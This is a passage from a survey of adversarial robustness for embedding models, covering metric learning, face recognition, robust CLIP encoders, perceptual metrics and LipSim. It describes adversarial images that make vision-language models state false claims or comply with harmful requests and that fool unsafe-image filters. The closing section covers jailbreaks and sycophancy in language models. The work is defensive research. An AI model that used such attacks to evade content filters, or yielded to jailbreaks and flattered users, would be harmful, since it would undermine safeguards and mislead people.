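This is impractical, because training works through small batches and selects its pairs along the way. The second version moves the maximum inside the sum and perturbs only one image in each pair:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i,j}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\ell(x_i,\;x_j+\delta).$$

A standard attack can now handle each pair as a separate problem. The same approach works for triplets, where the attack can change the anchor, the positive or the negative. The third version keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a pairing loss, which penalises the largest distance between an image's embedding and that of a permitted copy.

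Panum and colleagues trained their networks by perturbing the positive. They left the negatives unchanged because very small distances to negatives can make training unstable. Suppose a positive lies 0.5 from the anchor, a negative lies 0.9 away, and the margin is 0.2. The triplet loss is zero, so the clean triplet contributes no gradient. If an attack moves the positive to a distance of 0.8, the loss rises to 0.1 and the triplet contributes to training.

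To save time, training used a one-step attack from a random start. The test used five steps of PGD to push each test image away from its nearest neighbour of the same class. The budget was 0.01, or about 2.5 levels. The table shows how often an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class, before and after the attack. The first three datasets contain photographs, and their test classes did not appear in training. The last contains website screenshots, including phishing pages that imitate well-known brands.

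| Training | Birds | Cars | Products | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 59.1% → 3.9% | 74.0% → 1.4% | 71.8% → 0.7% | 78.2% → 35.7% |
| Triplet | 59.3% → 4.0% | 74.0% → 0.7% | 69.6% → 0.2% | 81.9% → 20.8% |
| Contrastive, adversarial | 58.2% → 20.3% | 72.1% → 35.7% | 66.7% → 53.6% | 76.8% → 56.7% |
| Triplet, adversarial | 53.4% → 16.9% | 71.9% → 36.2% | 64.0% → 39.3% | 79.1% → 54.7% |

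Ordinary metric learning gave almost no protection on the photographs, even when the attack budget was less than a third of the one usually used for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training helped on every dataset and lowered clean accuracy by at most 6 points. On the screenshots, it also did better than VisualPhishNet, an earlier phishing detector designed to be robust, whose accuracy fell from 64.0% to 42.8% under the attack.

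On products, the contrastive loss was 14 points more robust than the triplet loss, possibly because it keeps pulling an attacked positive towards the anchor, whereas the triplet loss stops once the positive is closer than the negative by the margin. But the contrastive loss isn't always more robust, since the two were about equal on cars and screenshots.

All of the robustness figures are probably too high, because the attack takes only five steps and pushes an image away from one neighbour, which is less direct than moving it towards a particular wrong class.

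### Clustering and the moving target

Ke argues that earlier defences for embedding networks covered only template matching, the easier case. To defend clustering, Ke first adapted methods designed for classifiers, replacing the label with the clean image's current embedding. Ke warns that this embedding changes as the network learns, which can prevent training from converging.

Ke's own method trains several networks together. It divides the training data into as many parts as there are networks, and each network trains on all but one. This gives the networks different weaknesses, so one altered image is less likely to fool them all. The method creates each adversarial example by attacking all the networks at once. Every network trains on these examples, and at test time the networks vote.

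The table shows the share of images whose nearest neighbour was correct, before and after ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8.

| Training | Birds | Cars | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.3% → 7.2% | 51.4% → 5.5% | 61.0% → 16.3% |
| Adversarial training | 53.2% → 18.0% | 40.0% → 14.2% | 57.3% → 38.1% |
| TRADES, adapted | 55.9% → 10.8% | 58.6% → 6.6% | 63.4% → 11.4% |
| Ke's ensemble | 52.8% → 24.0% | 54.7% → 22.8% | 58.7% → 43.2% |

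TRADES works well for classifiers but did poorly here. On clothes, the model trained with it was less robust than the one trained with no defence. This fits Ke's warning about moving targets, although poor tuning could also explain the result.

Ke also measured how well the clusters matched the true classes, using a score from 0 to 100. On birds, the attack reduced this score from 60.0 to 31.0 without a defence. After the attack, the score was 35.5 with adversarial training and 38.0 with the ensemble, so the ensemble's advantage in actual clustering was modest.

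Ke used a vote instead of averaging the embeddings because an average has a gradient, which could help the attacker, and a vote doesn't. That makes gradient masking a concern. However, each network in the ensemble was more robust on its own than the other methods, so the vote doesn't account for the whole improvement. Ke tried larger budgets and more PGD steps, but didn't test an attack designed for the vote.

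### A defence for face recognition

Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition*, instead left the recognition network unchanged. They argued that adversarial training may protect a face system only against the kinds of attack it was trained on. Other researchers had already fooled face systems with printed spectacle frames and paper stickers. These attacks change a small area of the picture a great deal, so a limit on the change to each pixel doesn't describe them.

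Since networks tolerate random noise fairly well, Ren and colleagues tried to make adversarial changes as harmless as random noise. They first tested ArcFace by adding random noise of a fixed total size to the top, middle or bottom of a face. Noise in one region hardly changed the similarity between two photographs, while the same amount in the other two had a much larger effect. They concluded that some kinds of change matter far less than others, and looked for a way to confine any perturbation to the harmless kinds.

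Principal component analysis, a simple version of this, describes each face as a weighted sum of standard patterns. Rebuilding a picture from only the 200 most important patterns removed much of the noise and brought the similarity scores back towards their original values. But it also changed the scores for clean photographs, because it removed some useful detail. Ren and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a second network to choose a suitable set of patterns for each picture.

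Because the method only processes the picture beforehand, it can work with a recognition system whose weights are secret. Ren and colleagues report applying it successfully to four commercial face recognition services without further training.

They also recognised that an attacker may know about the defence and attack it together with the recognition network. Such an attack is the more important test, because Athalye and colleagues had already broken other defences that clean the picture before recognition.

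### Robust CLIP and the frozen encoder

If a good encoder already exists, training can use its embeddings as fixed targets, which avoids Ke's problem of a moving target. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues did this in *Robust CLIP* (2024) for CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. CLIP is trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so a program can classify a picture by comparing its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on labelled pictures of dogs.

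CLIP's image encoder is also part of many vision-language models, such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which connect it to a language model to answer questions about pictures. An attack that moves the image embedding can therefore change what these models write.

With $f_0$ for the original image encoder and $f$ for the new one, the loss for an image $x$ is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|_2^2 .$$

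FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) uses a loss that closely resembles the pivot loss of Na and colleagues. In the pivot loss, however, the clean embedding comes from the network being trained, so it can change after every step.

FARE's targets are fixed and differ between pictures, so a network that collapsed or shrank its embeddings would have a high loss. FARE therefore needs neither labels nor a second loss term.

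The formula also covers the clean image, because $\delta=0$ is one of the permitted changes. If the loss for each of two pictures is 0.04, every permitted version of each picture has an embedding within 0.2 of its original target. Even if an attacker alters both pictures, the distance between their embeddings differs by at most 0.4 from the distance in the original CLIP. In practice, these bounds are not guaranteed, because PGD only estimates the maximum.

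### Effects on vision-language models

The main alternative was TeCoA, an earlier method that trains CLIP's image encoder adversarially to classify ImageNet pictures. Schlarmann and colleagues identified two weaknesses. TeCoA uses only the 1,000 ImageNet class names, so it may distort the embeddings of everything else. It also compares embeddings only by angle, so their lengths can change, although vision-language models use the lengths too. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) likewise describes TeCoA as prone to overfitting, and proposes guiding the training with good-quality text.

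FARE limits both kinds of change. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that moving an embedding a distance $D$ changes its cosine with any text embedding by at most $2D$ divided by the first embedding's original length. For example, if an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, the cosine changes by at most 0.1.

They trained each encoder for two passes through ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP. They then put the new encoders into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo without retraining any other part. The table gives zero-shot accuracy averaged over 13 datasets, LLaVA's score for describing pictures (CIDEr, where higher is better) and its accuracy in answering questions about them. Each cell gives the result on clean images, then the result under attack with a budget of 4.

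| Image encoder | Zero-shot accuracy | LLaVA captions | LLaVA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% → 0.0% | 115.5 → 3.1 | 74.5% → 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at budget 2 | 60.0% → 27.0% | 98.4 → 30.3 | 66.9% → 21.8% |
| FARE, trained at budget 2 | 67.0% → 20.5% | 109.9 → 31.0 | 71.7% → 23.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at budget 4 | 54.2% → 31.9% | 88.3 → 35.3 | 63.2% → 31.7% |
| FARE, trained at budget 4 | 61.1% → 32.4% | 102.4 → 40.9 | 68.3% → 30.5% |

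FARE was about as robust as TeCoA when both were trained with a budget of 4, and it kept much more of CLIP's ability on clean pictures. Its zero-shot accuracy on them was still 12 points lower than CLIP's on average, and the drop varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 96.0% on STL-10, a set of everyday objects and animals, but from 62.6% to 18.3% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. This may be because FARE trains the new encoder to match the old one's embeddings only on ImageNet, which consists mainly of ordinary photographs.

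The team also tested attacks meant to make LLaVA write a particular sentence, such as a false claim about vaccines, using six target texts with 25 pictures each. With the original encoder, every attack succeeded at a budget of 2. With either encoder trained at a budget of 4, no attack succeeded, even when its own budget was also 4. These attacks ran for 10,000 steps. Attacks of 500 steps were much less successful, so a short test would have made LLaVA look safer than it was.

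Attackers can design pictures to make a model comply with harmful requests. At a budget of 16, one such attack led LLaVA to comply with 24 of 40 harmful prompts with the original encoder and 15 of 40 with FARE. Without an attack, the figures were 12 and 13. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and say it may overestimate robustness. FARE made LLaVA somewhat worse at judging which objects were in a picture, with a score of 76.3 compared with 84.5 for the original encoder.

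### Sim-CLIP's Siamese version

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replaced the frozen encoder with a Siamese arrangement. The clean image and its adversarial copy both pass through the network in training. With $u$ and $\tilde u$ for the two embeddings and $\mathrm{sg}$ for the stop-gradient, the loss is

$$L=-\tfrac12\cos\big(\tilde u,\,\mathrm{sg}(u)\big)-\tfrac12\cos\big(u,\,\mathrm{sg}(\tilde u)\big).$$

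The stop-gradient in Sim-CLIP's loss has almost no effect, although Hossain and Imteaj write that it prevents collapse. The first term moves only $\tilde u$ and the second moves only $u$, so together they give exactly half the gradient of the plain loss $-\cos(\tilde u,u)$. A network that gives every image the same embedding would reach the lowest possible value of either loss. The formula also has no predictor, and SimSiam collapsed when Chen and He removed its predictor. Sim-CLIP probably avoids collapse because it starts from a trained CLIP encoder and changes it only briefly, with a small learning rate.

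Hossain and Imteaj prefer the cosine because they expect it to capture the meaning of a picture better than squared distance does. The practical difference is that FARE preserves the length of the embedding, while the cosine ignores it.

In their tests, Sim-CLIP nevertheless did better than FARE. When the encoders were trained and LLaVA was attacked at a budget of 4, LLaVA's caption score was 90.3 with Sim-CLIP and 83.5 with FARE. On clean pictures, the scores were 122.3 and 119.4. But Schlarmann and colleagues had measured only 40.9 for FARE under attack on the same dataset with the same budget. The attack in the Sim-CLIP tests was evidently much weaker, and the 7-point lead might not survive a stronger one.

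### Robust measures of visual similarity

If an encoder ignores invisible changes, its distances might also agree better with human judgement. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on NIGHTS, a dataset of picture triplets in which people decided which of two pictures looked more like a reference picture. An encoder answers correctly if the cosine similarity between its embeddings is higher for the reference and the picture people chose than for the reference and the other picture.

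The attack altered the reference picture, using 100 steps and a budget of 4. In the table, DINO is an encoder trained without labels or captions. DreamSim is a leading similarity measure that combines three encoders and was trained on NIGHTS itself.

| Encoder | Agreement with people, clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% |
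| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% |
| DINO with FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% |

Adversarial training improved agreement both on clean pictures and under attack, without the usual trade-off between the two. Croce and colleagues suggest that this training makes the network rely less on fine textures and more on features that people also use, such as shape. The same encoders still lost accuracy in ordinary classification, so the benefit on clean pictures depends on the task. After further training on NIGHTS, agreement on clean pictures was almost the same with ordinary CLIP (95.4%) and FARE (95.3%), but under attack it was 0.0% with CLIP and 85.6% with FARE.

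Adding attack steps hardly lowered the robust scores, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did no better than the gradient attack. A large enough budget reduced accuracy to zero. These results make gradient masking less likely.

The team then built a simple filter for sexual images. It compares a new picture with 1,500 labelled ones, divided equally into safe, borderline and unsafe, and copies the label of the closest match. The attacker knows the encoder but not the labelled pictures. At a budget of 8, the share of unsafe pictures that the filter labelled correctly changed as follows:

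| Encoder | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% |
| DreamSim | 95.6% | 5.4% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 79.0% | 70.4% |
| CLIP with FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% |

FARE did best here, probably because it preserves more of what CLIP originally learned. It was weaker against attacks that try to make the filter block harmless pictures, and the share of safe pictures labelled correctly fell from 88.6% to 50.6%.

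Croce and colleagues also tested the detector that the makers of LAION-5B used to remove unsafe pictures from it. LAION-5B is a very large public collection of web images. The detector recognised 99.6% of unaltered unsafe pictures, 28.2% when an attacker knew only its encoder, and none when the attacker knew the whole detector. Combining it with the robust encoder raised detection under the first kind of attack to 91.0%. But the combination labelled only 9.3% of attacked safe pictures correctly and flagged the rest as unsafe.

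### LipSim and a guarantee from a bounded slope

All of these results depend on the strength of the attack. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, built a similarity measure with a mathematical guarantee. Their network is 1-Lipschitz, which means that the embedding never moves farther than the image does:

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2 .$$

LipSim limits the slope everywhere because each layer is built so that it can't increase distances, whereas MadNet's approximate bound depends on the slope at a single image.

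The embeddings have length 1, so when a change to a picture moves its embedding, its cosine with another picture changes by at most the length of that movement. This is useful for a system with a fixed threshold. Suppose a filter measures distance as 1 minus the cosine and treats pictures closer than 0.3 as duplicates. A copy at a distance of 0.1 then remains a match after any change that moves its embedding by less than 0.2.

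For a choice between two pictures, Ghazanfari and colleagues derived a more precise result. Let $x$ be the reference, $a$ the picture that the network finds more similar and $b$ the other one. The difference between the two cosines is

$$M=f(x)^\top\big(f(a)-f(b)\big).$$

An attack on $x$ moves $f(x)$ by at most $\|\delta\|_2$, so it can change $M$ by at most $\|\delta\|_2$ times the distance between $f(a)$ and $f(b)$. The choice therefore stays the same for every change shorter than

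$$R=\frac{M}{\|f(a)-f(b)\|_2}.$$

Suppose the cosines are 0.9 and 0.7 and the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ are 0.8 apart. Then $M$ is 0.2 and $R$ is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. An older general bound, which doesn't use the distance between $a$ and $b$, guarantees only 0.1. On the 0 to 1 pixel scale, a length of 0.25 lets an attacker change a single value by 63 levels or 100 values by 6 levels each. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 picture by one level would take a length of 1.5.

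Ghazanfari and colleagues trained the network to imitate DreamSim's embeddings and then trained it further on NIGHTS with a margin. A larger margin strengthened the guarantee but made clean choices slightly less accurate:

| Training margin | Clean | Guaranteed at radius 0.14 | At 0.28 | At 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

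DreamSim, which has no robustness guarantee, agreed with people on about 96% of choices between images that had not been attacked. Under an attack of length 2, its score fell to 0.9%, while LipSim with the smaller margin scored 72.2%.

In later tests by Croce and colleagues, where attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4 levels, the most robust version of LipSim scored 32.8% and CLIP with FARE scored 74.3%. Changing every value by 4 levels produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 6, more than 14 times the largest radius in the table, so LipSim's guarantee doesn't cover such attacks. The robust CLIP encoders withstood larger attacks in practice, but nobody has proved that a better attack won't defeat them.

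### Consistency training for language models

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) applied the same idea to text, with changes to a prompt in place of changes to pixels. They paired plain prompts with versions that added a user's wrong opinion or a "jailbreak", wording meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request. One method trains the model to give its own answer to the plain prompt when it receives the altered one. The other penalises the squared distance between the model's internal activations on the altered prompt and the original model's activations on the plain prompt, which stay fixed, much as FARE does with embeddings. Both methods reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken view, by similar amounts, but training on answers worked better against jailbreaks. *Position* (2026)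 describes sycophancy as a failure of invariance, but a model can also become too invariant. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested these two methods and two others on two smaller models, using hints that named an answer to a multiple-choice question. After training, hints that named the correct answer had lost about as much influence as hints that named a wrong one. Every hint in training came before the question, and the training's effect was usually much weaker when the hint came after the answer options. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that consistency training can also make existing misalignment worse.
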